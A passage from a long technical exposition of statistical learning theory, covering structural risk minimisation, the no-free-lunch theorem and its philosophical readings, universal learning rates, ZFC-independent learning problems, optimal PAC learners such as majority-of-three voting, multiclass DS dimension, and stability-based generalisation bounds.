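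For neural networks, Vapnik suggested building a nested sequence by increasing the number of units in a layer, relaxing a limit on the size of the weights, or reducing the smoothing applied to the inputs. Limiting the size of the weights leads to weight decay, a standard technique that adds a multiple of the squared weights to the training error. He reported tests on handwritten digits from US mail, with 9,709 training and 2,007 test examples. A five-layer network trained by plain ERM had a test error of 5.1 per cent. A special form of weight decay reduced this to 4.1 per cent, smoothing the inputs reduced it to 3.95, and a variant that fitted a separate predictor around each test input reduced it to 3.3. People misread about 2.5 per cent of the digits. The difference between 4.1 and 3.95 per cent is only three digits and means little, but the fall from 5.1 to 3.3 is about 36. These results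 support controlling capacity in general, but they don't test the formula for the penalty, which is a worst-case bound and tends to be too large.

An extreme form of the method treats every hypothesis as a class of its own. Each hypothesis is described in bits, in a language where no description is the beginning of another, and a hypothesis with a b-bit description gets the weight 2⁻ᵇ. These weights add up to at most 1, so the penalty is at most √((b + ln(2/δ))/(2m)). With 50,000 messages, a rule that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a penalty of about 10 percentage points. Choosing the hypothesis with the lowest sum of training error and penalty is called the minimum description length principle.

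This resembles Occam's razor, the maxim that the simpler of two explanations is preferable when both fit equally well. But the description language is arbitrary, and another language could describe the first hypothesis in 3 bits and the second in 100,000, or the reverse. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David conclude that no hypothesis is inherently better at generalising than another. Short descriptions help because there are few of them and the learner committed to the language before seeing the data. A provider who designed the language after reading the messages could give the lookup table a very short description, but the bound would no longer apply.

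## What the guarantee assumes and why it is a common standard

Before seeing the data, one must choose a hypothesis class for ERM or a ranking of classes for structural risk minimisation. The no-free-lunch theorem rules out a learner that needs neither choice and works for every distribution.

### No learner succeeds on every distribution

The theorem appeared earlier in the proof that no algorithm can learn a class of infinite VC dimension. If there are more than 2m possible inputs, then for every learner given m examples there is a distribution where a rule with zero risk exists, but the learner has at least a 1/7 probability of returning a rule with risk 1/8 or more.

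That proof relied on the learner having no information about the labels outside its sample. To make this step exact, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David fix the inputs in the sample, let v be one of the 2m inputs outside it, and pair each labelling of all 2m inputs with the one that differs from it only at v. Both labellings in a pair produce the same sample, so the learner returns the same hypothesis, which is right at v under one labelling and wrong under the other. The average error at v over all labellings is therefore exactly one half, which leads as before to an expected risk of at least 1/4 under some labelling.

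An expected risk of at least 1/4 cannot come only from a few samples with very high risk, because the risk never exceeds 1. If the risk is at least 1/8 with probability p, its expected value is at most p + (1 − p)/8, so p must be at least 1/7.

The worst-case expected risk is higher on larger domains. If there are at least k times as many inputs as examples, every learner has an expected risk of at least 1/2 − 1/(2k) under some labelling. Twenty yes-or-no features give 1,048,576 possible inputs, so for every learner with 10,000 examples there is a distribution that some rule fits perfectly but on which the learner's expected risk is at least 49.5 per cent. A learner that ignored its data and always returned that rule would make no errors on that distribution.

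The pairing argument does not depend on how the learner works. If a quantum computer receives the examples as ordinary data, both labellings in a pair put it in the same initial state. It then applies the same gates, and its measurement yields each hypothesis with the same probability in both cases. Its probabilities of error at v under the two labellings therefore add to 1, as they do for a classical learner that tosses coins, and the rest of the proof still holds. When the labels are random, the label of an unseen input is independent of everything the computer received, so no amount of computation can recover it. The argument does not apply to quantum examples, because the state the learner receives includes the label of every input that D can produce, so changing one label changes the data.

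The theorem's name comes from stronger claims that Wolpert and Schaffer made in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate these claims with someone who guesses each morning whether the breakfast oatmeal will be tasty. Three mornings have eight possible histories. Any method of guessing makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the last. If all eight histories are equally probable, every method has an expected error rate of one half.

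Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) applies this to two scientists who choose from the same list of algorithms. One uses cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data held back from training, and the other uses a different rule. According to the theorems, there is no prior reason to prefer the first scientist's hypothesis.

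Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this conclusion depends entirely on the uniform average. If all labellings are equally probable, the labels in the sample carry no information about the remaining labels, so learning is impossible by assumption. The version with 1/8 and 1/7 does not need this average, and it shows only that each learner fails on some distribution where another learner would succeed.

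### What justifies empirical risk minimisation

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies inferring unobserved cases from observed ones. Logic cannot justify this, because the future could differ from the past without contradiction. Experience cannot either, since expecting such inferences to work again because they have worked before is itself an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald read the no-free-lunch theorems as a mathematical version of Hume's point about logic.

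They first observe that ERM is defined only once someone supplies a class H as well as data, so it makes sense to ask whether ERM uses that class well. For a finite class, the expected risk of ERM exceeds the lowest risk in the class by at most √(ln|H|/(2m)). With the mail provider's 1,000 rules and 2,000 messages, this bound is 4.2 percentage points. The opposite method, which picks the rule with the most training errors, has an expected risk within 4.2 points of the worst rule's. Anyone who has settled on a class therefore has a reason to prefer ERM.

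This is consistent with Wolpert's result. If every label is decided by a fair coin toss and the domain is large, nearly all the rules have a risk close to one half, so it hardly matters whether a method finds the best or the worst.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who found a logical slip in Hume's argument. Every inference from experience needs some assumption, but it does not follow that all of them need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. The mail provider needs to assume that spam reuses certain words, and people who know about spam can debate that. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that this does not defeat Hume. The assumption about spam rests on earlier experience, which rests on further assumptions, and these soon fall outside machine learning. They defend a conditional justification, in which a reason to believe that H contains a good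 rule is also a reason to trust ERM's choice from H, given enough data.

Harman and Kulkarni's book *Reliable Reasoning* (2007), cited in Sterkenburg's *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, treats the guarantee as a statement about the reliability of a method. On this reading, a method is reliable if most samples lead it to a good rule. The guarantee strictly implies nothing about the particular filter produced from one sample, so a provider with an unlucky sample can get a bad filter from the same reliable method that everyone else uses.

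Sterkenburg's 2026 sequel, also titled *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, describes two ways to close this gap. The first, from the statistician Ronald Fisher, is to reason that either the filter's training error is close to its risk or something exceptional has happened, and to dismiss the exceptional case. The second, from Jerzy Neyman, is to trust such filters as a policy, because that policy will rarely go wrong in the long run.

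### Falsifiability and Occam's razor

Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would refute it. He equated simplicity with falsifiability and proposed a measure of falsifiability that he thought matched the number of free parameters. Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik (2009), like Harman and Kulkarni, argue that the VC dimension is a better measure.

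A perfect fit is evidence for a class only if the class could have failed to fit. Cut-offs and sine waves differ in this respect, even though each class has one parameter. Cut-offs can produce only 21 of the 1,048,576 labellings of 20 points, so almost any set of labels would refute the claim that some cut-off fits perfectly. Sine waves can produce every labelling of 20 suitably chosen points, so no labels on those points could refute the same claim about sine waves.

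Researchers disagree about whether this supports Occam's razor. Vapnik has suggested that statistical theory should perhaps discard the principle, because the results do not favour rules with few parameters. Sterkenburg defends a limited version of it. Only classes of finite VC dimension are guaranteed uniform convergence and learnability, and lower dimensions give stronger guarantees. Someone who wants these guarantees should therefore keep the class simple, in the sense of low capacity. This kind of simplicity, unlike description length, does not depend on the language used to write the rules.

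Two objections limit what the argument can show. Pedro Domingos points out that a small class helps only if it contains a good rule, and that the theory gives no guidance on which class to choose. Daniel Herrmann constructs an "Anti-Occam algorithm" that selects small classes of complicated hypotheses and has a parallel guarantee. A provider with 1,000 page-long formulas gets the same bound as one with 1,000 single words, provided both fixed their lists in advance.

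Sterkenburg accepts both points and applies the argument to classes rather than to individual hypotheses. Even then, choosing a class only for its low capacity would lead to a class with a single rule, which leaves nothing to learn. Prior knowledge has to provide the reason for choosing a larger class, by indicating how large it must be to contain a good rule.

The 2026 sequel extends the argument to structural risk minimisation, in which the learner uses training error to help decide how much capacity to allow. But the learner still has to choose how to divide the rules into classes. With 2,000 messages and δ = 0.01, ERM over all 500,500 rules of up to two words has a margin of 6.8 percentage points between training error and risk. Making the one-word rules a separate class, with equal weight, reduces the margin to 5.7 points for those rules and raises it to 6.9 for the others. Whether the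 division helps depends on which kind of rule is best for D, and D is unknown. The theory therefore gives a reason to prefer low-capacity classes as far as one's knowledge allows, but no reason to think that simple rules are more often true.

### Independent examples from one distribution

In learning theory, Hume's uniformity of nature takes the form of the i.i.d. assumption. The sequel cites Grünwald's view that this is one of the few modelling assumptions that may hold quite well in some situations, and notes that Glenn Shafer is more sceptical. The assumption has two parts, independence and a common distribution, and how much the guarantee weakens depends on which one fails.

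Without independence, a large sample can contain little information. Suppose mail goes out in batches, so that the provider's 2,000 messages are 20 different messages with 100 copies of each. A rule's training error is then an average over only 20 independent draws. For one fixed rule at 99 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap by 36 percentage points instead of 3.6. More batches would lower this bound. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that guarantees for ERM extend to stationary sources, whose statistical behaviour does not change over time, but not much further.

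More old data does not help if future cases come from a different distribution. If a new spam campaign makes up 20 per cent of future mail and rule 412 misses all of it, the rule's risk rises from 14 per cent to about 31 per cent, although its training error is unchanged. The comparison with other rules is no longer reliable either, because a rule that was slightly worse on the old mail might catch the new campaign. To bound the risk again, the provider needs labelled messages from the campaign or an assumption about how the new mail resembles the old.

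A learner's predictions can themselves change the distribution that produced its data, because people act on them. The philosopher Kevin Kelly objects to arguments from statistical learning theory partly for this reason. For example, spammers rewrite their messages to get past a spam filter, but the guarantee covers only the mail as it was before the filter was switched on.

### A measure for any kind of learner

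Vapnik complained that researchers had developed many learning algorithms without clearly stating the problem these were meant to solve. His own statement has three components: a source of inputs, a supervisor that labels them, and a machine that can implement a given set of functions. He leaves open how the machine chooses among the functions.

The PAC definition is neutral in the same way. It refers to the data a learner receives, the rule it returns and the rule's error on fresh cases. When efficiency matters, it also includes the time and memory used. A neural network, a group of people and a quantum computer can all be judged on these terms. If two of them return the same rule, its risk is the same however each arrived at it.

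Under this neutral standard, classical and quantum learners with unlimited time need the same number of ordinary examples. A classical computer can simulate any quantum circuit to any desired precision, though it may take exponentially longer, so a classical learner can return each hypothesis with practically the same probability as a quantum one. A quantum advantage must then come from using less time or memory, or from data in quantum form. When time is limited, the distinction between needing less time and needing fewer examples is less sharp, because a fast learner may need more examples than a slow one.

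A fair comparison must also keep the loss, the permitted distributions and the target the same for both learners. If one learner receives quantum examples and the other ordinary ones, a difference in sample complexity reflects the data as well as the machines. The standard measures only prediction. Kelly's other complaint is that Occam's razor should help find the true theory, and low risk does not guarantee that a theory is true.

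### Worst-case and fixed distributions

PAC bounds must hold even for the worst-case distribution, and real data are rarely that unfavourable. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Theory of Universal Learning* that this distribution can change with the sample size, whereas in practice the data source stays fixed as the learner collects more data.

The difference is large even for a finite class in the realisable setting. A rule with 1 per cent risk makes no mistakes in about one in 23,000 samples of 1,000 examples, and in about one in 540 million samples of 2,000 examples. For a fixed distribution, the expected risk of ERM therefore falls exponentially. The worst-case curve falls only as 1/m because the distribution can change with the sample size m. At each m, there is a distribution under which some bad rule has a risk of about 1/m and makes no mistakes in about 37 per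 cent of samples.

Bousquet and colleagues define a universal rate as one that holds for every realisable distribution, with constants that may depend on the distribution. They prove that, apart from trivial classes, the best possible rate is either exponential, 1/m or arbitrarily slow.

| Class | VC dimension | Worst-case rate | Universal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 word rules | at most 9 | 1/m | exponential |
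| Cut-offs on the real line | 1 | 1/m | 1/m |
| Block rules (described below) | infinite | none | exponential |
| All functions on the real line | infinite | none | arbitrarily slow |

Cut-offs are learned more slowly than the word rules because imperfect cut-offs can have risk arbitrarily close to zero, so there is no smallest nonzero risk to detect. For the block rules, the inputs are divided into infinitely many blocks, with k inputs in block k, and each rule assigns the label 1 only within a single block. The class shatters every block, so its VC dimension is infinite. But one example with label 1 reveals the relevant block, leaving only finitely many rules. Until such an example arrives, the learner can answer 0 everywhere.

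Whether the rate is exponential or slower depends on whether an adversary can keep asking yes-or-no questions forever, with some rule in the class consistent with any finite run of answers. An adversary can do this for cut-offs by asking about a point in the middle of the remaining range, because either answer leaves a smaller range to ask about next. This fails for block rules because the questions soon run out after one answer of 1.

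*Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (2024) finds four possible rates for ERM in the realisable setting. In the agnostic setting, where the class may contain no perfect hypothesis, Hanneke and Xu (2025), in *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning*, find three for ERM's excess risk: exponential, faster than 1/√m, and arbitrarily slow. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) shows that the best possible learner has one further rate, just short of exponential. For classes where the best learner has that rate, ERM must be slower.

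Universal rates describe learning curves better than PAC bounds do, but a provider cannot use them to work out how many messages to collect, because the constants depend on the unknown distribution D. One compromise is to prove results for restricted families of distributions. For example, Bousquet and colleagues cite exponential rates for standard algorithms under margin assumptions, which limit how many inputs lie near the boundary between the labels. Some gains from quantum examples also depend on a particular distribution of inputs.

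### Averages under a prior

A Bayesian learner assigns prior probabilities to the possible distributions, updates them on the data and returns the rule with the lowest expected risk. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that if the prior represents the learner's actual beliefs, no other method is better according to those beliefs. Guarding against distributions that the learner considers practically impossible then seems wasteful.

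The two approaches often agree on when evidence is weak. Suppose the provider puts the chance that one of the 1,000 rules is perfect at 1 per cent, and otherwise expects all of them to be coin tosses. If exactly one rule labels ten messages correctly, the updated chance is still about 1 per cent, because this result is almost as likely when all the rules are coin tosses as when one is perfect. Uniform convergence also implies that ten messages are weak evidence, without requiring a prior.

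A Bayesian average is only as reliable as its prior, and under Wolpert's uniform prior no learner beats guessing on unseen inputs. A worst-case bound is the same for people with different priors, so it is more suitable as a common standard. It also applies to Bayesian methods, since they too return a rule with a risk. Many practitioners choose priors for convenience rather than belief, and then rely on theorems showing that the method converges for every distribution in the model.

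### Learning problems that set theory does not settle

A class of yes-or-no rules is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. For more general problems, there may be no comparable test. Ben-David, Hrubeš and colleagues (2017), in *A learning problem that is independent of the set theory ZFC axioms*, consider an unknown distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1 that is concentrated on countably many points. From a sample, the learner must return a finite set that contains almost all the probability. No proof from ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, can establish or rule out a learner that does this for all such distributions.

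The proof translates learning into a game. Alice receives a finite set of points and sends a few of them to Bob, who must name a finite set that contains all of Alice's. With whole numbers, Alice can send the largest, and Bob names every whole number up to it. With real numbers, the outcome depends on how many sizes of infinity lie between the whole numbers and the reals. If there are none, as the continuum hypothesis states, two points are enough. If there are infinitely many, no fixed number is enough. The learning problem is solvable exactly when some fixed number is enough, and ZFC is compatible with both cases, so ZFC cannot settle whether the problem is solvable. Therefore, learnability in this general setting cannot be characterised by any quantity that, like the VC dimension, has lower bounds that can each be certified by finitely many points and rules.

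Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that this case may never arise in practice. A "learner" here is any mathematical function from samples to sets, even one that no computer could evaluate. *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis* (2019) argues that no algorithm solves the problem, so the problem is not learnable if learners must be algorithms.

Undecidability can also affect ordinary classification, in a different way. *From Undecidability of Non-Triviality and Finiteness to Undecidability of Learnability* (2021) shows that no algorithm can determine, for every class, whether it is learnable. ERM still learns any class with finite VC dimension, but no general procedure can determine whether a given class's VC dimension is finite.

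Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026), in *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, study a setting closer to practice, in which the data contain only positive examples. Medical records, for example, may list confirmed cases of a disease without certifying anyone as free of it. They construct a class of VC dimension two for which ZFC cannot settle whether a deterministic proper learner exists. Some rules in the class consist of one large set plus a single extra point, and a learner can never tell from the data whether that point is positive. A learner that picks the extra point at random will probably avoid a serious mistake, and provably succeeds. A deterministic learner has to rely on variation in the sample, and whether that is enough depends on the size of the large set. This difficulty arises only on enormous domains. On every countable domain, which includes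 anything a digital computer can store, three combinatorial conditions settle the question within ZFC.

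## Learning rules that need fewer examples than empirical risk minimisation

In the realisable setting, ERM's guarantee contains a factor ln(1/ε) that is missing from the lower bound for all learners. Some ERM rules need those extra examples, but combining several ERM runs can remove the need for them. In problems with very many labels, or with convex losses in high dimensions, some ERM rules fail however much data they are given, although other methods succeed.

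### An ERM rule that wastes examples

Suppose there are 100 equally likely inputs and the correct label of each is 0. The class contains the all-zero rule and 100 other rules, each of which labels a different input as 1 and the rest as 0. No rule labels two inputs as 1, so the class cannot shatter a pair, and its VC dimension is 1.

ERM may return any rule that makes no mistakes on the sample. A bad ERM rule marks an input that has not yet appeared, so its risk stays at 1 per cent until all 100 inputs have appeared. When i inputs are missing, the next new one takes 100/i draws on average, so seeing all 100 takes an average of 100·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100), or about 519 draws. A good ERM rule returns the all-zero rule unless the sample contains a label of 1. This is right from the start here, because the true rule is all-zero. If the true rule marked one input, the good ERM rule would need 100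 draws on average to find that input.

With k inputs, the bad rule needs about k·ln k draws to get its risk below 1/k. If ε = 1/k, that is about (1/ε)·ln(1/ε) examples instead of a number of order 1/ε.

For this class, one can choose the better ERM rule, but that is no longer possible if the all-zero rule is removed from the class. Suppose there are 101 inputs, the true rule marks one of them, and D is uniform over the other 100. Every label in the sample is 0, but a proper learner must still mark some input, and it cannot distinguish the right one from those that have not appeared. It will usually be wrong until nearly all of the 100 have appeared. An improper learner can return the all-zero rule immediately. Høgsgaard (2025), in *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning*, cites a theorem that, for every d, there is a class of VC dimension d on which every proper learner incurs the factor ln(1/ε).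 An optimal learner must therefore be able to return rules outside the class, and a majority vote among hypotheses is an easy way to do so.

### Voting among several ERM runs

Hans Simon made the decisive step in 2015. Suppose ERM produces a hypothesis h, and a second run produces g from data that include a fresh sample. If h errs on a large region, many of the fresh examples fall in that region, and g labels all of them correctly. So g is accurate where h fails, and the two rarely err together.

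Let L = ln(m/d). ERM trained on m examples has a risk of order (d/m)·L, so about d·L of m fresh examples fall in its error region. ERM trained on d·L examples has a risk of order (ln L)/L, which is roughly the fraction of the region on which g also errs. Multiplying the two gives (d/m)·ln L, so the factor ln(m/d) is reduced to ln ln(m/d).

Simon's simplest algorithm trains ERM on the first third of the data, on the first two thirds and on all of it, then takes a majority vote. Adding more voters shrinks the extra factor further but does not remove it. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed it with a recursive algorithm that sets aside three blocks of data and makes three recursive calls, each leaving out a different block and including the other two. Each group of voters therefore has a block that it was not trained on but that all the voters in the other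 groups label correctly. Simon's argument then applies at each level of the recursion, and the final vote needs only (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, up to a constant. This matches the lower bound and settled a question that had been open for decades.

Hanneke's scheme requires about m^0.79 runs of ERM. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that bagging does equally well with about 18·ln(2m/δ) runs. Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, draws random samples with replacement from the training data, runs ERM on each and takes a majority vote. Hanneke's proof relies on fresh examples, so it does not carry over to bagging, where even a moderate number of random samples together cover almost all the data. Larsen instead compares the vote with an imaginary one over every possible resample.

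Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, proved that a majority vote of three runs on separate thirds of the data has the optimal average risk, but their high-probability bound still had a doubly logarithmic factor. They also showed that Simon's nested version cannot avoid that factor, so training the three voters on disjoint data matters. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, then proved the optimal high-probability bound.

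The numbers of runs below are for 65,536 examples and δ = 0.01.

| Voting method | Runs of ERM | Data for each run | Extra factor in the sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon's nested vote | 3 | one third, two thirds, all | doubly logarithmic |
| Hanneke's recursion | 6,561 | overlapping two-thirds | none |
| Bagging | 295 | random resamples | none |
| Majority of three | 3 | separate thirds | none |

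Some ERM algorithms slow down sharply as the sample grows, so running ERM fewer times does not always reduce computation. Høgsgaard gives an optimal learner that never runs ERM on more than 550d examples at a time.

### Why two error sets rarely overlap

The proof for the majority of three begins with the set of inputs that each voter mislabels, E₁, E₂ and E₃. The vote is wrong only where at least two voters are wrong, so

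R(vote) ≤ P(E₁ ∩ E₂) + P(E₁ ∩ E₃) + P(E₂ ∩ E₃).

Let p(x) be the probability that ERM mislabels x when trained on a random block of b = m/3 examples. The blocks are independent, so two voters both mislabel x with probability p(x)². The expected overlap is the average of p(x)² over inputs x drawn from D, and the expected risk of one voter is the average of p(x).

Squaring helps wherever p(x) is small, so it remains to show that p(x) is rarely large. Let G be the set of inputs with p(x) > a, and let β be its probability under D. A block contains about βb examples from G, and ERM labels all of them correctly. If βb were much larger than (d/a)·ln(e/a), the ordinary guarantee for ERM would make its error rate within G almost always less than a/2. But the average error rate within G is above a, by the definition of G. So β cannot be that large, and for some constant C,

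P(p(x) > a) ≤ C·d·ln(e/a)/(a·b).

The average of p(x)² is the integral of 2a·P(p(x) > a) over a from 0 to 1. The factor of a cancels the a in the denominator of the bound on P(p(x) > a), leaving 2C·(d/b) times the integral of ln(e/a), and that integral equals 2. The expected overlap is therefore at most 4C·d/b, with no logarithm of the sample size. The integral for the average of p(x) has no factor of a to cancel the 1/a, so the logarithm returns.

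In the 100-input example, a single run of the bad ERM rule on 300 examples nearly always has a risk of 1 per cent. If the rule always marks the lowest-numbered missing input, at least two of three runs on separate blocks of 100 examples mark the same input about 54 per cent of the time, so the average risk of the vote is 0.54 per cent. If the rule instead chooses among the missing inputs haphazardly, at least two runs mark the same input about 3 per cent of the time.

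This argument bounds the average risk, but a PAC guarantee must also limit how often the vote is much worse than average. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy therefore consider q fresh inputs and bound the probability that all of them fall in the overlap. They add the inputs one at a time and repeat the argument about G for each, conditioning on the earlier inputs being in the error set. Taking q close to ln(1/δ) gives a risk of at most 10⁷·(d + ln(1/δ))/m with probability at least 1 − δ.

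With d = 1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this bound requires more than a billion examples, while a standard bound for a single run of ERM requires about 800. The theorem shows how the sample size grows as ε shrinks, but a practitioner could not use it to decide how much data to collect.

### Between the realisable and agnostic settings

The two settings need sample sizes of order 1/ε and 1/ε², and many real problems lie between them, with a best hypothesis that makes few mistakes but some. Let L* be the lowest risk in the class. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, give a learner whose excess risk, with probability at least 1 − δ, is at most a constant times

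√(L*·(d + ln(1/δ))/m) + (d + ln(1/δ))/m.

The learner does not need to know L* or δ. A lower bound going back to Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi shows that no learner, proper or not, can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor at any value of L*. When L* is zero, only the second term remains, and it is the optimal realisable rate. When L* is a fixed fraction such as 12 per cent, the first term dominates for large samples and gives the usual agnostic rate.

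ERM already matches the bound when L* is well above zero. For smaller L*, ERM's known guarantee multiplies the d-dependent part of the first term by √ln(1/L*) and that of the second by ln(m/d). The first factor is modest, at about 1.5 when L* is 12 per cent and 2.6 when it is 0.1 per cent. The constants in the new bound are far larger than these factors. With d = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound exceeds 1, and so guarantees nothing, unless there are at least 1.9 billion examples.

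The new learner is built from a leave-one-out problem rather than a vote among ERM runs. In this problem, the learner has m inputs and all their labels except one, and must pick one of the two ways to complete the labelling. If each complete labelling is a corner of an m-dimensional cube, the two completions are the ends of an edge, and a prediction rule puts an arrow on every edge, pointing to the completion it picks. The number of leave-one-out mistakes is the number of arrows pointing away from the true labelling.

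Mathiasen and colleagues prove that one can choose the arrows so that at most r + 120·√(dr) + 7202·d of them point away from any corner, where r is the number of mistakes that the best hypothesis makes on that labelling. The coefficient of 1 on r is important because the coefficient of 15 in an earlier construction by Philip Long could leave the learner with a risk of 15 times L*. To obtain an ordinary classifier, Mathiasen and colleagues average predictions based on successively longer parts of the sample.

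*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies the case where each input has a fixed label but no hypothesis in the class need get every label right. A learner can then safely memorise the labels it has seen and use ERM to help predict the rest. If any two hypotheses differ on at most K inputs, and δ is fixed, this takes about K^(1/3)·d^(2/3)/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. This improves on d/ε² when K is well below d/ε³. If K is infinite, the number of examples needed again grows as 1/ε².

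*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (Zou, 2026) allows hypotheses that are undefined on some inputs, such as a half-plane rule that gives no answer near its boundary. An undefined answer counts as a mistake. A class of such hypotheses with finite VC dimension is still learnable, but ERM may fail on it. Zou's learner needs only order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples, the same as for ordinary classes.

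### Problems with many labels

In the results so far, a bad ERM rule increases the number of examples needed by at most a logarithmic factor when every hypothesis gives a yes-or-no answer for every input. With an unlimited number of labels, such a rule can fail completely. Daniely, Sabato and colleagues (2013), in *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle*, give an example in which each hypothesis corresponds to a set A of inputs. It labels every input in A with the name of the set, "A", and every other input with a star, so a single example from A reveals the whole hypothesis.

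Suppose the true set is empty, so every label is a star. A good ERM rule keeps answering "star" until it sees the name of a set. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 it needs 93 examples, however many inputs there are. A bad ERM rule returns the hypothesis for the set of all inputs that have not appeared. This hypothesis fits the sample perfectly and is wrong on every other input. With 1,000 equally likely inputs and 100 examples, its risk is at least 90 per cent. With infinitely many inputs, no sample size is enough for the bad rule on every distribution, although the class is learnable.

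Uniform convergence fails here because the class contains so many hypotheses that fit the sample and err elsewhere. Daniely and colleagues suggest that a good ERM rule considers only a few hypotheses for each possible true hypothesis. In the example, the good rule returns only the true hypothesis or the one that answers "star" everywhere. But choosing a good ERM rule is not a general solution. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems*, found that even for linear classes some ERM rules need more examples by a factor that grows with the number of labels. They turned to leave-one-out rules, which led them to a replacement for the VC dimension.

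The replacement, now called the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz (DS) dimension, is the largest n for which the class shatters some set of n points, under a new definition of shattering. The class's labellings of the points must now include a pseudo-cube, which is a finite, non-empty collection of labellings in which every labelling has, for each point, a neighbour in the collection that differs from it only at that point. With two labels, a pseudo-cube must contain all 2ⁿ labellings, so the DS dimension equals the VC dimension.

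With more labels, a pseudo-cube can be sparser. If one point can have the label a, b or c and another the label 1, 2 or 3, the six labellings a1, b1, b2, c2, c3 and a3 form a pseudo-cube. An older measure, the Natarajan dimension, requires two labels for each point, with every combination of them present. For two points, that means four combinations. The six labellings contain no such set of four, so their Natarajan dimension is 1, while their DS dimension is 2.

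Pseudo-cubes make learning hard because knowing all the labels but one does not determine the last. At least two members of the pseudo-cube remain possible, and any prediction is wrong for at least half of them. If the class contains pseudo-cubes of every size, no amount of data overcomes this. Brukhim, Carmon and colleagues (2022), in *A Characterization of Multiclass Learnability*, proved the converse, so a class is learnable exactly when its DS dimension is finite. Their learner produces a short list of plausible labels for each input, then chooses from the list. They also settled a question from the 1980s by constructing a class with Natarajan dimension 1 and infinite DS dimension, which shows that the Natarajan dimension does not determine learnability.

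Their sample size grew as D^(3/2), where D is the DS dimension. Pabbaraju (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning*, reduced this to linear growth by proving Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz's conjecture about the density of the graph that links neighbouring labellings. This result limits the number of leave-one-out mistakes, so a majority vote among leave-one-out rules needs only 9.64·(D + ln(2/δ))/ε examples in the realisable setting.

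This bound also applies to yes-or-no labels, and its constant is modest. For a VC dimension of 100 and ε = δ = 0.01, it requires about 100,000 examples, compared with about 280,000 for the standard ERM bound. An optimal learner's bound therefore need not have a constant as huge as the one in the theorem on the majority of three. The drawback is that computing the leave-one-out rules may require a search through the whole class.

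In the agnostic setting, the sample size is, up to logarithmic factors,

D/ε + (N + ln(1/δ))/ε²,

where N is the Natarajan dimension. *Sample Complexity of Agnostic Multiclass Classification* (2025) had found this form with the then unknown realisable sample size in place of D, and Pabbaraju supplied the missing value. *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning* (2026) explains the division of labour between the two dimensions. The DS dimension controls whether the learner's list contains the correct label at all, and the Natarajan dimension controls the cost of choosing from the list. The larger dimension therefore appears only in the term that grows more slowly as ε shrinks.

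Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, extends the realisable result to programs that generate text one token at a time. Even if a single wrong token makes the whole output wrong, the number of examples needed to learn to reproduce complete outputs of any length is at most the worst-case bound for learning the next-token rule, up to a constant. The result assumes that some rule in the class generates every training text exactly.

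### Learning through stability

Uniform convergence can also fail when the hypotheses are vectors and the loss is convex, as in much of numerical optimisation. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir, Srebro and Sridharan (2010) showed in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* that such problems can be learnable even when some ERM rules fail.

In a simple case, each example has 5 million features, each switched on or off by an independent fair coin toss. The learner chooses a vector w of length at most 1, and its loss on an example is the sum of w_j² over the features j that are on. The best choice is w = 0, which has zero risk. But with 20 examples, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one feature is off in all of them. A vector with a 1 in that position and zeros elsewhere has zero training error but a risk of one half, and ERM may return it. More examples help when the number of features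 is fixed, but for any sample size, a large enough number of features causes the same failure.

Adding a penalty λ|w|² to the training error, where |w| is the length of w, solves the problem by making w = 0 the only minimiser. The penalty works more generally because it makes the learner stable, meaning that replacing one training example hardly changes the loss of the learner's output.

Stability controls the generalisation gap. Let w be the output on the original sample and w′ the output after a fresh example replaces example i. Because w′ is learned without example i, its average loss on that example equals the learner's expected risk. The average loss of w on example i equals the expected training error. The expected gap is therefore exactly the average difference between these two losses, and the calculation involves no other hypothesis in the class.

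To bound this difference, suppose that the loss on any example changes by at most ρ times the distance w moves, and let r be the distance between w and w′. Because of the penalty, each penalised training error is at least λr² lower at its own minimiser than at the other, which gives a total of at least 2λr². The two errors differ in only one example, so this total is also at most 2ρr/m. Therefore r is at most ρ/(λm), and the expected gap is at most ρr ≤ ρ²/(λm).

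A larger λ makes the learner more stable but makes it fit the training data less closely. If the best vector has length at most B, the penalty adds at most λB² to the expected excess risk. Setting λ = ρ/(B√m) balances the two effects and gives an expected excess risk of at most 2ρB/√m. In the example, ρ is 2 and B is 1, so 6,400 examples guarantee an expected excess risk of at most 0.05 for any number of features.

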